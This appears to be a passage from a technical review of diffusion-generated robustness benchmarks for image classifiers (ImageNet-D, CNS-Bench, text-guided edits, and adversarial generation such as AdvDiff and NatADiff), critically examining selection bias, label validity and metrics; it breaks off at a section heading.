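Hard-image mining means searching a pool of images for ones that classifiers get wrong. Ideally, a hard test set would contain images that every model misclassifies, but future models can't be tested yet. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a set of surrogate models and kept an image only if all of them misclassified it. They call a failure transferable if models not used in the selection also misclassify the image.

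They tried between one and eight surrogates and chose four. Three were CLIP models: ViT-L/14, a version of it that takes larger images, and one built on a ResNet-50. The fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Graduate students checked the remaining images, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then assessed the quality of the labels. The released set has 3,764 images with changed backgrounds, 498 with changed textures and 573 with changed materials.

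### What selection does to a score

On the full pool, CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 95.79% of background pictures, 94.02% of texture pictures and 93.75% of material pictures. The table shows other models' accuracy on the selected set, in percent. The multimodal language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, had an easier task because they chose between only two answers.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
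|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.77 | 27.19 | 10.28 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 32.34 | 12.64 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67 | 32.70 | 9.27 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 54.87 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA, two answers | 79.32 | 76.02 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4, two answers | 88.77 | 77.57 | 71.96 |

Selecting only images that a classifier gets wrong can produce such a drop by itself. Suppose classifier A gets 950 of 1,000 valid pictures right, and someone keeps only the 50 it got wrong. A's accuracy falls from 95% on the full pool to zero on the pictures that remain.

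Classifier B, which was not used in the selection, also gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right. If B's errors were independent of A's, B would still score about 95% on the 50 kept pictures. But if 40 of B's 50 errors fall on the same pictures as A's, B gets only 10 of the 50 right, or 20%. This drop from 95% to 20% measures how much the two classifiers' errors overlap, not how often either one fails on the kind of picture in the pool.

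We can't learn this from ImageNet-D either. A classifier that failed on all 4,835 pictures could still score about 96% on the pool. Zhang and colleagues report pool accuracy only for CLIP ViT-L/14, which is a surrogate, so we don't know whether ResNet-101 would have scored 90% or 60% on it. Bansal and Grover's unselected pictures are more useful for roughly estimating average performance, though they came from different prompts and an older generator.

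The image selection also weakens one of the paper's comparisons. Zhang and colleagues point out that ImageNet-D is harder than ObjectNet even though it changes only one property at a time, while ObjectNet changes several. But they chose ImageNet-D's images because four models had failed on them, and ObjectNet's photographs were not selected this way.

### The same selection applied to photographs

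The paper's most informative control is ImageNet (Failure), a set of the ImageNet photographs that the surrogates got wrong. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% on these photographs and 21.9% on ImageNet-D, LLaVA scored 41.43% and 49.65%, and MiniGPT-4 scored 65.22% and 71.96%. All three did worse on the photographs, so the low scores on ImageNet-D are not evidence that generated pictures are especially hard. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a success because it means that generated pictures can expose shared errors about as well as photographs can, and more cheaply.

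The comparison isn't quite fair to the photographs, because some of them have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) applied ImageNet-D's selection rule to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and used the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues to identify the wrong labels. The rule kept 10.8% of the photographs, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. By these figures, a mislabelled photograph was between five and six times as likely to be kept as a correctly labelled one.

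If the same share of ImageNet (Failure) is mislabelled, and CLIP ViT-B/16 never matched a wrong label, its accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs was about 19%, close to its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. With mislabelled photographs excluded, photographs and generated images selected in this way seem about equally hard for CLIP ViT-B/16.

Guo says that this exercise can't measure the quality of the released ImageNet-D, which has different pictures and was checked by people, but it does show how much that quality depended on the human check. A generated picture that doesn't show its intended class is equivalent to a mislabelled photograph, and the surrogate models would have collected such pictures in the same way. The ImageNet-D paper gives the number of pictures in the final set but not the number that people rejected, which would have been a useful measure of Stable Diffusion's errors.

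Zhang and colleagues found that as they increased the number of surrogates from one to eight, models outside the selection did worse, although the decline slowed after four. They take this as a sign that the pictures became harder. But in Guo's photographs, the share of wrong labels also rose with the number of models, from 28% among those that one ResNet-50 got wrong to 61% among those that 66 classifiers got wrong. If nobody had checked the pictures in the surrogate experiment, which is unclear, part of the decline could come from a growing share of out-of-class pictures.

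Wrong labels explain a good part of the errors that models share, but far from all of them, at least for photographs. Guo took the photographs that at least 50 of his 66 classifiers got wrong, and 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on them. Two independent relabellings confirmed that 444 of these photographs show only the labelled class. The same models reached 44% on those, so models do share real errors on valid pictures.

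### How independent are the tested models?

ResNet-101 was likely to repeat some of the surrogate ResNet-50's errors because it has the same basic design and was trained on the same photographs. VGG19 and ViT-L/16 have quite different designs but did no better, which suggests that design matters less here than the training photographs or the test images.

The CLIP models that weren't used to select the images scored about 22%, roughly twice as much as the ImageNet classifiers, even though three of the four surrogates were CLIP models and one would expect selection to hurt other CLIP models most. The ImageNet classifiers probably scored lower because they would have done much worse than CLIP on the whole pool, as they did on Bansal and Grover's pictures, but confirming this would require their accuracies on that pool.

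The baseline ResNet-50 in the paper's data augmentation experiment scores 10.22% on ImageNet-D, which doesn't fit the description of the method. A ResNet-50 that helped select the images should score exactly zero on them. Perhaps the baseline had different weights from the surrogate ResNet-50 used in the selection. Different weights also allowed a second ResNet-50 to recognise some of the pictures in Wiles and colleagues' set. The surrogate may instead have chosen from a longer list of classes than the baseline did. A shorter list for the surrogate can't explain the score, because a class that doesn't rank first among 113 can't rank first among 1,000.

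LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 both get all their image information from a surrogate model. LLaVA's image network is CLIP ViT-L/14, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the version for larger images. MiniGPT-4 uses a different image network, so it is a better test of whether the failures transfer.

The scores of these language models also need adjusting, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. One answer was the correct class and the other was the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated highest. If a model knows the answer for a share k of the pictures and flips a coin for the rest, its score is

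k + (1 − k)/2

MiniGPT-4's 88.77% on ImageNet then corresponds to k ≈ 78%, and its 71.96% on ImageNet-D to k ≈ 44%. The drop is 34 points in k, compared with 17 in accuracy. LLaVA's 49.65% corresponds to k ≈ 0. On the material pictures it scored 36.28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose CLIP's wrong answer more often than the correct one, as one might expect of a model with CLIP's image network.

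Kisel and colleagues warn that weak wrong options inflate multiple-choice scores. Here the wrong option was about as tempting as possible, but there was only one, so guessing would score 50% on average. MiniGPT-4's 72% therefore can't be compared with ResNet-101's 13% to judge which model recognises more.

Zhang and colleagues also note that LLaVA-NeXT scored lower than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D (64.76% against 71.95%), though it beats LLaVA-1.5 on other benchmarks. The LLaVA-NeXT version with that score uses a 34-billion-parameter language model called Hermes-Yi. The version with the same language model as LLaVA-1.5 scored 72.9%, slightly more than LLaVA-1.5, so the lower score seems to come from the change of language model.

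### How many classes did the models choose from?

CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 74.64% on ImageNet and about 95% on the generated pool. This suggests the generated images are far easier to classify than photographs, but only if CLIP had the same number of classes to choose from in both tests. The paper doesn't give that number for either test.

When classifying the photographs, the models probably chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, not just the 113 in ImageNet-D. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) lists 75.5% for the same CLIP model on the ordinary ImageNet test, almost the same as its score on these photographs. A choice among 113 classes should have produced a much higher score. ResNet-101's 67.66% also fits this explanation. The network normally scores about 77% on the whole validation set, and a shorter list of answers should have raised that score. The lower figure could come from testing it only on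 photographs of the 113 shared classes while still scoring against all 1,000.

The list of possible answers was probably shorter for the generated pictures. One of CLIP's wrong answers in the paper is "mixing/salad bowl", which is ObjectNet's name for the class that ImageNet calls "mixing bowl". A later replication also suggests a shorter list. Sahota's *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D* (February 2025) tested CLIP ViT-B/32 with only the benchmark's own labels as possible answers. The model scored 25.07%, not far from the 21.61% that Zhang and colleagues report for it.

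The number of classes a model can choose from can greatly affect how many images it gets wrong. In one of Guo's tests, a photograph qualified only if a ResNet-50 misclassified all ten crops of it and had low confidence in the correct label. When the model could choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the photographs qualified, compared with 2.3% when it could choose only among the 200 classes in the test.

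The pool's 20-point lead in accuracy over ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that Stable Diffusion's images are easier to classify than photographs, since some or all of the lead may come from an easier classification task. CLIP ViT-L/14's drop from about 95% on the pool to zero on the selected set would occur with any list of labels, as long as both sets used the same one.

### A bench labelled as swimming trunks

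The paper shows errors by CLIP ViT-L/14, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket". Both wrong labels fit the setting, as one would expect from a spurious correlation between an object and its usual surroundings. In other errors, CLIP mistook one kitchen item for another, labelling a spatula with a freckled texture "measuring cup" and a painted ladle "mixing bowl".

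Zhang and colleagues looked further into this with nearest-neighbour retrieval, using CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs whose features were most similar to those of ImageNet-D pictures. For pictures with changed backgrounds, CLIP returned either photographs with a similar background or photographs of an object that often appears with that background.

The wrong objects add little information, as with the snail photographs that Wiles and colleagues retrieved, because the same features had already led to the wrong labels. The shared scenery is more informative, but the paper includes only a handful of examples and no count of how often it occurred.

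As with the fly on a flower, we would need pictures of the same bench with and without the swimming pool to prove that the pool caused the error. Another possible explanation is that the picture included a swimmer, in which case "swimming trunks" would be a correct label for something in it. Zhang and colleagues say that people checked for pictures with a single class, but neither of the questions they asked the crowd workers was about other objects, so the graduate students must have done any such check.

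### When an object counts as valid

Each worker saw a picture with the name and definition of the prompted class and answered two questions. The first was whether they could recognise the desired object, bearing in mind that it might have a rare background, texture, material or style. The second was whether the object in the picture could be used as the desired object. According to the paper, a yes to either question was enough for a picture to count as valid.

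The second question is reasonable in some cases, because some of the prompts describe objects that hardly exist, and people may hesitate to call a very strange chair a chair even though they could sit on it. But usefulness is a loose standard for a test with mutually exclusive classes. If the prompt is for a measuring cup and Stable Diffusion draws a coffee mug, the picture passes because one can measure flour with a mug. A classifier that predicts "coffee mug" is then marked wrong even though its label is better.

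This worry is greatest for changed materials and textures, which alter the object itself. Materials make up 6% of the nuisances but 12% of the final pictures. If the team generated the same number of pictures for each combination, an unusual material was about twice as likely as the average nuisance to produce a picture that all four surrogates misclassified and that passed the human check. Unusual materials may be harder for classifiers, or they may more often turn the object into something that resembles another class.

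The quality controls were designed to catch careless workers. Each task of up to 20 pictures included one obvious match, one obvious mismatch (such as a ladle labelled "chair") and two pictures that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. A careful worker would pass them but could still accept the mug.

In total, 679 workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement. The paper doesn't define agreement, but it most likely means the share of answers that accepted the label. The figure covers only a sample of the set, because with ten answers per picture, 1,540 tasks could cover at most 3,080 of the benchmark's 4,835 pictures.

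Even if 9% of the pictures were out-of-class and always counted as errors, ResNet-101's accuracy on the rest would rise only from 12.6% to 13.9%, so pictures that the workers would have rejected can't explain the low scores. It is still unclear how many of the pictures they accepted fit the classifier's answer at least as well as the official label. Workers could settle this by choosing between the two labels without knowing which was which. This test would also measure human accuracy, which the paper doesn't do. Its statement that people easily recognise the objects is based on workers approving a label they had already been shown.

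### Augmentation, architecture and training data

Researchers often try to make classifiers more robust by altering the training photographs, for instance by adding noise or changing textures. Zhang and colleagues tested four such methods on a ResNet-50: SIN, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment. All four reduced errors on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. On ImageNet-D, their accuracy was between 8.75% and 10.09%, below the baseline's 10.22%. They conclude that ImageNet-C does not represent real robustness.

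Improvements on ImageNet-C would not necessarily carry over to ImageNet-D. More than three-quarters of ImageNet-D's images have a changed background, and there is no obvious reason why training on noisy images should help a network tell a bench from its surroundings. Training with altered textures might help on the texture images, but the paper reports only overall scores for these methods. ImageNet-D would also barely show an improvement on ordinary generated images, because it excludes every image that any surrogate model classified correctly.

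Moving from an ordinary vision transformer to the newer Swin and ConvNeXt designs raised accuracy on ImageNet and on changed backgrounds, but slightly lowered it on changed textures and materials. Pretraining ConvNeXt on a larger version of ImageNet improved accuracy on all three kinds of change. Differences of a few points are hard to interpret because each model's score partly reflects how closely it resembles the surrogates. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a later test set, is better suited to comparing architectures because it records the strength of each change.

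Training on generated pictures had by far the largest effect. The team fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus 111,098 generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.86%. A control network trained with the same number of extra ImageNet photographs, with the same class distribution, reached only 10.4%. Most of the gain must therefore come from the generated pictures rather than from extra training on these classes.

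It is less certain what the network learned from the extra pictures, because they came from the same generator and the same kinds of prompts as the test. With over 115,000 pictures for 61,811 combinations, the network may well have trained on other pictures of plungers on badminton courts. It could have learned to ignore backgrounds, or just become familiar with how Stable Diffusion draws a plunger. Its gain on ObjectNet's photographs was 1.3 points larger than the control's, which suggests that at least a little of what it learned applies beyond generated pictures.

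### Later scores

Few people seem to have published scores for newer models. Sahota's replication, a blog post for the software company Voxel51, also tested Apple's image model AIMv2, which scored 41.92%, compared with 25.07% for CLIP ViT-B/32 on the same list of labels. AIMv2 may recognise these objects better, or it may just make different mistakes from the CLIP models used to choose the pictures. Testing both models on the unselected pool would help show which, since AIMv2 should have no advantage there if it merely makes different mistakes.

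## Changing one property of an image and keeping the rest

Adding "on a flower" to Wiles and colleagues' prompt could change the whole picture, including the fly. To isolate one property, a researcher needs two versions of the same picture that differ only in that property. *CNS-Bench*, a benchmark presented at the ICCV vision conference in 2025, generates a picture and then repeats it with more and more snow, fog or cartoon style. *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions* (Mofayezi and Medghalchi, 2023) instead edits ImageNet photographs with text instructions.

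### Adding snow by degrees

A longer prompt can rearrange the picture even when the starting noise is the same, and it offers no way to ask for slightly more snow. *CNS-Bench* uses a method from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, which makes a small adjustable addition to the generator's weights. A layer with weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + s·BA

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W, and s is the strength of the change. At s = 0 the generator works as before.

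During training, W stays frozen and only B and A change. They learn to move the noise prediction in the direction in which a description of the change would move it. In Gandikota and colleagues' version, the training target is

ε(x, c) + η [ε(x, c₊) − ε(x, c₋)]

where x is the noisy picture, c names the subject, c₊ and c₋ describe it with more and less of the property, and η is a fixed weight. For *CNS-Bench*, the descriptions were a class name with and without a phrase such as "in heavy snow". Once the slider is trained, raising s strengthens the effect.

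The slider is off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which largely settle the layout, and on for the rest, so a fox tends to stay in the same place and pose while the snow builds up around it. The team named each class with a word learned by Textual Inversion, as Vendrow and colleagues had done.

The researchers trained 1,400 sliders, which control how strongly a change is applied to a generated image, one for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes. Eight changes are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo), and six are conditions such as snow, rain, fog and sandstorms. Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated 50 pictures per combination at each of six strengths from 0 to 2.5, for a total of 420,000. After filtering, 192,168 remained, with the same number at each strength. The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers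 on these pictures, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers.

The strength is a setting on the generator and doesn't measure how much snow there is. Raising it by 0.5 improved the picture's match with the requested change, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of cases. People could clearly see the change in 24% of pictures at strength 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Because each combination has its own slider, strength 2 may also add more snow to a picture of a fox than to one of a canoe.

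A slider may also change more than the intended property. The team trained a separate slider for each class, partly to capture whatever usually accompanies the change in that class. If pictures of huskies in snow often include a sledge, the husky snow slider could add a sledge too.

### How accuracy falls

The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent, averaged over all 14 changes. The last column shows the relative corruption error, where lower is better. To compute it, the team added up a classifier's extra errors at all strengths of each change, divided the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, and averaged the ratios over all changes.

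| Classifier | Type | Strength 0 | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2.5 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | state-space model | 91 | 89 | 80 | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B | transformer, newer training | 91 | 88 | 79 | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 93 | 89 | 79 | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 89 | 85 | 73 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer, older training | 87 | 82 | 69 | 0.926 |
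| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 91 | 85 | 72 | 0.945 |

These classifiers lose at most about 2 points up to strength 1, which is expected because most pictures still look unchanged. ResNet-50 loses about 6 points at strength 1.5 and about 18 at strength 2.5.

The team also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a given classifier misclassifies it. Failures build up gradually with snow, but most cartoon-style failures occur around strength 1.5, possibly because classifiers switch to ImageNet's class "comic book". If so, the list of labels is partly at fault, since "comic book" is a fair description of a cartoon. The sudden rise in failures could also mean that the slider turns the picture into a cartoon rather abruptly between strengths 1 and 1.5.

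The ranking of classifiers sometimes depends on the strength of the change. With the cartoon style, the order by accuracy lost was the same at every strength. With the painting style, ViT-B/16 held up best at a low strength but did worse than the others at high ones, so a test at a single strength could have ranked it first or last. Some of these reversals exceed the error bars, but the bars cover only one standard error, and with 14 changes and several strengths a few reversals would occur by chance. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen et al. (2025) varied image corruptions continuously and found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed, which independently supports testing at graded strengths. They also compared the networks with people, whereas *CNS-Bench* has no data on human accuracy for its images.

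### When the object disappears

A high slider setting can destroy the object as well as change the weather or style. To measure this, the team took 20 pictures per class for snow and for the cartoon style, and dropped those whose class was already doubtful at strength 0. That left 2,966 pictures at each strength. They accepted the ones that strong classifiers recognised easily, and two people judged each of the roughly 2,700 others. The class was still clear in 98% of pictures at strength 1, 92% at 1.5, 84% at 2 and 71% at 2.5. Without filtering out the unclear pictures, even an ideal classifier could lose up to 29 percentage points of accuracy at the highest strength.

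The usual CLIP filter compares a picture only with its class name, and the similarity also falls for valid pictures, such as a fox half covered in snow or drawn as a cartoon. Such pictures tend to be hard for classifiers too. On the labelled pictures, a CLIP filter strict enough to catch 90% of the out-of-class images also removed 36% of the valid ones. The remaining pictures were easier, so accuracy seemed to fall less than it did.

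The team's filter runs four checks and discards a picture that fails at least two. One check compares the picture with the class name, and another compares it with the class name plus the change, so a picture of a fox in snow can pass the second even if it fails the first. The other two compare the picture with its version at strength 0, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without captions or labels. The filter discarded 88% of the out-of-class images and 12% of the valid ones. ResNet-50 was about as accurate on the pictures that passed as on those that people had approved. The method needs an unchanged version of each picture, which Bansal and Grover's images, for instance, don't have.

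In a user study of the finished benchmark, two people checked each of 300 random pictures, and three (1%) were out-of-class, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 3%. This rate averages over all strengths, and the out-of-class pictures are probably concentrated at the highest ones. If 29% of the pictures at strength 2.5 are out-of-class before filtering, a filter with these error rates would leave about 5%. Those would explain about 4 of the 18 points that ResNet-50 loses at that strength, so most of the drop probably reflects real classifier errors.

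A picture stays in the benchmark only if all six of its versions pass the filter, which makes the comparison between strengths fair but removes more than half the pictures. The remaining pictures are those whose object withstood the strongest change, so the benchmark probably understates how much heavy snow lowers accuracy on an arbitrary picture.

The filter may also favour CLIP and DINOv2, since it uses both models. The team left ImageNet-trained networks out of it to avoid the same kind of bias. Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 are among the classifiers whose accuracy drops least: CLIP ViT-L/14 falls from 87% to 82% and DINOv2 ViT-L from 92% to 86%. But both were also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, so they may just be more robust.

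### Comparing the generated pictures with photographs

On the unshifted images, a ResNet-50 scored 68% when the prompts used plain class names and 74% when they used words learned from ImageNet. On the filtered benchmark, it scored 91%. The choice of prompt and filter therefore changed the score by 23 points, even without a shift such as added snow.

ResNet-50 scores 91% on the filtered generated pictures and 80% on ImageNet's photographs, but this doesn't mean that generated pictures are easier to recognise. The filter removed the doubtful ones, and the team found that their 100 classes give a higher starting accuracy than all 1,000 do. The filtered pictures also barely separate strong classifiers from weak ones. ResNet-18 is one point behind ResNet-50 on them, at 90%, but almost 9 points behind on ImageNet's photographs.

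The team compared generated weather with real weather using *OOD-CV*, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object with changes in pose, shape, texture, context or weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on the collection's 8,627 training pictures, so this was not a standard ImageNet classifier. On generated pictures of the same objects, its accuracy stayed around 95% up to strength 1.5 and began to fall at 2, and fog reduced it most. On the real photographs, it scored 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 62.5% in fog, but only 24 of them showed fog.

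The team suspects that the photographs are harder for reasons other than weather, such as poor image quality or objects partly out of view. Their figures support this. They used CLIP to sort the photographs by weather, and accuracy on those it couldn't classify was 67%, about the same as on clearly snowy or rainy ones. But the generated pictures may also be unrealistically clean. Separating the two explanations would take photographs of the same objects with and without snow.

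The evidence for the benchmark's drawing styles is stronger. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and pictures they had generated. Its accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. The generated styles must therefore have something useful in common with real ones. But the team had modelled eight of their 14 changes on ImageNet-R, and they report no control network fine-tuned on other altered pictures, so training on any varied styles might have helped. The result also provides little evidence about the weather pictures.

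### Editing a photograph

Starting from a photograph avoids doubts about whether the generator can draw the object. But to edit a photograph with a diffusion model, one must first find the noise from which the model would have produced it. *NULL-Text Inversion for Editing Real Images Using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady et al., 2023) describes a way to find it.

The program first runs the denoising process backwards, from the photograph to noise, and records the grid at each step. Running forwards again with strong guidance would miss the original photograph. The prediction that guidance makes without the prompt actually uses a vector for an empty text, and the program adjusts that vector separately at each step k until the forward run follows the recorded path:

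minimise over ∅(k): ‖z(k−1) − S(ẑ(k), ∅(k), c)‖²

Here z(k−1) is the recorded grid, ẑ(k) the current one, ∅(k) the empty-text vector, c the description of the photograph and S a single denoising step. The generator's weights and the description don't change. An editor can then replace "a fox" with "a fox in the snow" and rerun the process. For part of the run, the program reuses the original attention maps, which link words to regions, so the layout stays roughly the same.

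This method preserves the layout, but the generator redraws the whole picture and can damage the object. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter method, which marked the outline of each animal and put the original animal back at every denoising step, so only the background could change. More complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.23 points on average. This is close to the comparison missing from the fly experiment, since the animal stays the same.

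### What the text edits did to accuracy

Mofayezi and Medghalchi chose 1,000 validation photographs, ten per class, and edited each with a randomly chosen prompt from up to five groups. Typical prompts were "a pencil drawing of a [class]", "a [class] in the fog", "a wooden [class]" and "a [class] on the moon". They ran 24 classifiers on the edited images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for six of them.

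| Classifier | Type | Photographs | Colour | Context | Drawing | Weather | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 82.1 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 50.8 | 69.3 | 63.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 64x4d | convolutional | 81.2 | 65.7 | 70.5 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 64.9 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 82.5 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 47.7 | 66.9 | 60.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 80.2 | 61.1 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 67.4 | 56.6 |
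| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 74.1 | 57.8 | 64.5 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 73.3 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 40.0 | 58.1 | 50.3 |

Drawings were the hardest for every classifier, and ResNet-50 lost 33 points on them. The texture figures are harder to interpret because the texture prompts apply only to furniture, tools and structures. The accuracy on photographs seems to cover all 1,000 pictures, so part of the texture drop may come from the choice of classes.

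AugMix, which mixes each training photograph with heavily altered copies, improved ResNet-50 by 3 to 8 points in every group and by 2 points on the unedited photographs. It gave no improvement on ImageNet-D, perhaps because it helps mainly with moderately difficult images.

Mofayezi and Medghalchi present it as an advantage that their method needs no manual labelling, and write that a failed edit leaves the picture undamaged. They don't report checking the edited pictures or measuring the classifiers' accuracy on photographs that went through the process without an edit. Part of the accuracy drops they report could therefore come from the process itself.

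Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, ran that control with the same editing technique. They turned photographs from 15 ImageNet classes into noise and reconstructed them without an edit. ResNet-50 scored 79.86% on both the originals and the reconstructions, ViT-B's score didn't change either, and ConvNeXt lost 0.2 points. Passing a photograph through Stable Diffusion therefore has little or no effect on these classifiers' accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that the traces a diffusion model leaves in the pixels don't confuse them, though they may still have trouble with objects that the model invents.

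They then had a language model change one part of each picture's caption, such as the background or an adjective, and edited the photographs to match. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 5.8 points to 74.0%. In a check of 50 edited pictures, 15 people found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% always counted as errors, they alone would lower ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.9% to about 75.9%, more than half of the drop. One edit that made the original label implausible turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labeled "space bar".

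Mofayezi and Medghalchi's accuracy drops are two to six times as large as Prabhu and colleagues' for the same type of network. Many of Mofayezi and Medghalchi's edits are more drastic, such as turning a photograph into a crayon sketch or moving a dog to Mars. Prabhu and colleagues also used CLIP to discard edits that didn't match the new caption, and it is unclear how many of Mofayezi and Medghalchi's pictures would have passed that check.

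### Convolutional networks against transformers

Mofayezi and Medghalchi conclude that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers. Their best evidence is the comparison of ConvNeXt-B with Swin-B. Swin-B is slightly more accurate on the original photographs but scores 2 to 6 points lower than ConvNeXt-B in all five groups. Convolutional networks also did better in tests without diffusion models. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports 51.3% accuracy for ConvNeXt-B and 46.6% for Swin-B on ImageNet-R, though the two are nearly equal on ordinary photographs. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) found the same advantage on simulated images for networks of matching size and accuracy.

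ConvNeXt's lead doesn't extend to convolutional networks in general. In the same table, ViT-B/32 is less than a point more accurate than ResNet-50 on the unedited photographs, but it beats ResNet-50 in all five groups of edited pictures, by 8 points on drawings. It also beats DenseNet-201, another convolutional network, in all five groups, even though DenseNet-201 is more accurate on the unedited photographs (75.2%). ViT-B/16 and the convolutional ResNeXt-50 both score about 80% on the unedited photographs and average about 61% on the edited pictures.

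*CNS-Bench* reports a lower relative error for DeiT3-B, a transformer, than for ConvNeXt-B (0.610 against 0.686). This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which didn't include DeiT3. ViT-B/16 has much the same design as DeiT3-B and learned from the same ImageNet photographs, but its relative error is 0.926. The gap between these two transformers is about four times the gap between DeiT3-B and ConvNeXt-B, so how a network is trained seems to matter more here than whether it uses convolutions or attention. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that ConvNeXt beat a ViT on nearly every factor in a set of rendered images, but that result also depends on how each network was trained.

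DeiT3-B's lead over ConvNeXt-B also depends on the measure. ConvNeXt-B is at least as accurate at every strength, and its relative error is higher only because it starts from a higher accuracy and so can lose more. When *CNS-Bench* corrected for ordinary accuracy, much as effective robustness does, ConvNeXt did better than DeiT3.

The team also concludes that self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels before learning the classes) improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. The baseline is the same weak ViT-B/16. Three networks with such pretraining had relative errors of 0.636 to 0.732, well below the baseline's 0.926, but DeiT3-B, which learned only from labelled ImageNet photographs, did better than all three.

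## Images generated to be misclassified

The images in ImageNet-D came from fixed prompts, and classifiers were used only afterwards, to select the images they misclassified. A program can instead use a classifier's output during generation to steer an image towards a chosen wrong label. The aim is an image that people recognise as a tiger, for example, but that the classifier labels "toilet paper".

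### Altered photographs and new pictures

An input designed to make a classifier fail is called an adversarial example. The best-known kind starts from a photograph x with the correct label y. A program looks for a small change δ to the pixel values such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change too faint to notice. In its comparison tests, *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) lets each colour value change by at most 8 out of 255 levels. A standard method called projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how each pixel affects the classifier's error, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases that error, and repeats, trimming any shift that exceeds the limit. The photograph still shows the same object, so its label stays correct.

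A generated adversarial example doesn't have to stay close to an original image, so the program can vary the object's shape, colour and surroundings. This gives the program many more ways to cause an error, but these variations may also change what the picture shows.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-A, uses its title phrase for unaltered photographs that classifiers misclassify. In *NatADiff* (2025), Collins, French and colleagues set out to generate images that resemble such photographs.

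### Steering the generator

AdvDiff, the earlier method, shifts the picture at each denoising step to raise the classifier's probability for a chosen wrong class, and also adjusts the starting noise. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.8% of the resulting ImageNet pictures, but ResNet-152 misclassified only 20.5% and Inception v3 only 14.9%. A version that steered away from the correct class, without aiming at a particular wrong one, raised the last two figures to 52.0% and 42.7% but produced worse images.

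Collins and colleagues suggest why such errors transfer poorly. The easiest way to satisfy both the generator and the classifier is often an ordinary picture with a faint harmful pattern, much like a PGD image. Their method, NatADiff, tries to make the wrong class influence the visible content instead. At each step, it replaces Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise prediction with

ε̂ = ε(z) + (1 − μ)ω[ε(z, c) − ε(z)] + μρ[ε(z, c₂) − ε(z)] − sβg

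Here z is the noisy grid, c is the prompt "tiger" and c₂ is the prompt "toilet paper and tiger". The weights ω and ρ are both 7.5, and μ is 0.2, so four-fifths of the text guidance comes from c and one-fifth from c₂. In the last term, g is the direction that raises the classifier's score for "toilet paper" fastest, β is the noise level and s is the steering strength. If μ and s are both zero, only ordinary guidance remains.

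To compute g, the program estimates the finished picture from the current grid and runs several transformed copies of it through the classifier. Crops and rotations tend to disrupt faint pixel patterns, so averaging over the copies favours features that survive them. The classifier does not influence roughly the first 30% of the process. During part of the run, the program also adds noise back and repeats each step so that the generator can repair any damage.

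If the classifier doesn't return the wrong target class at the end, the program tries again with a larger s, up to five attempts in all. The target is either a random wrong class or the one whose name is most similar to the correct class according to CLIP's text network.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several related methods, including one that protects the most important regions of the picture. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), many of these methods need access to a classifier's internal gradients. Researchers therefore mostly test them on that same classifier or check whether the errors transfer to others.

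### Success rates and a missing baseline

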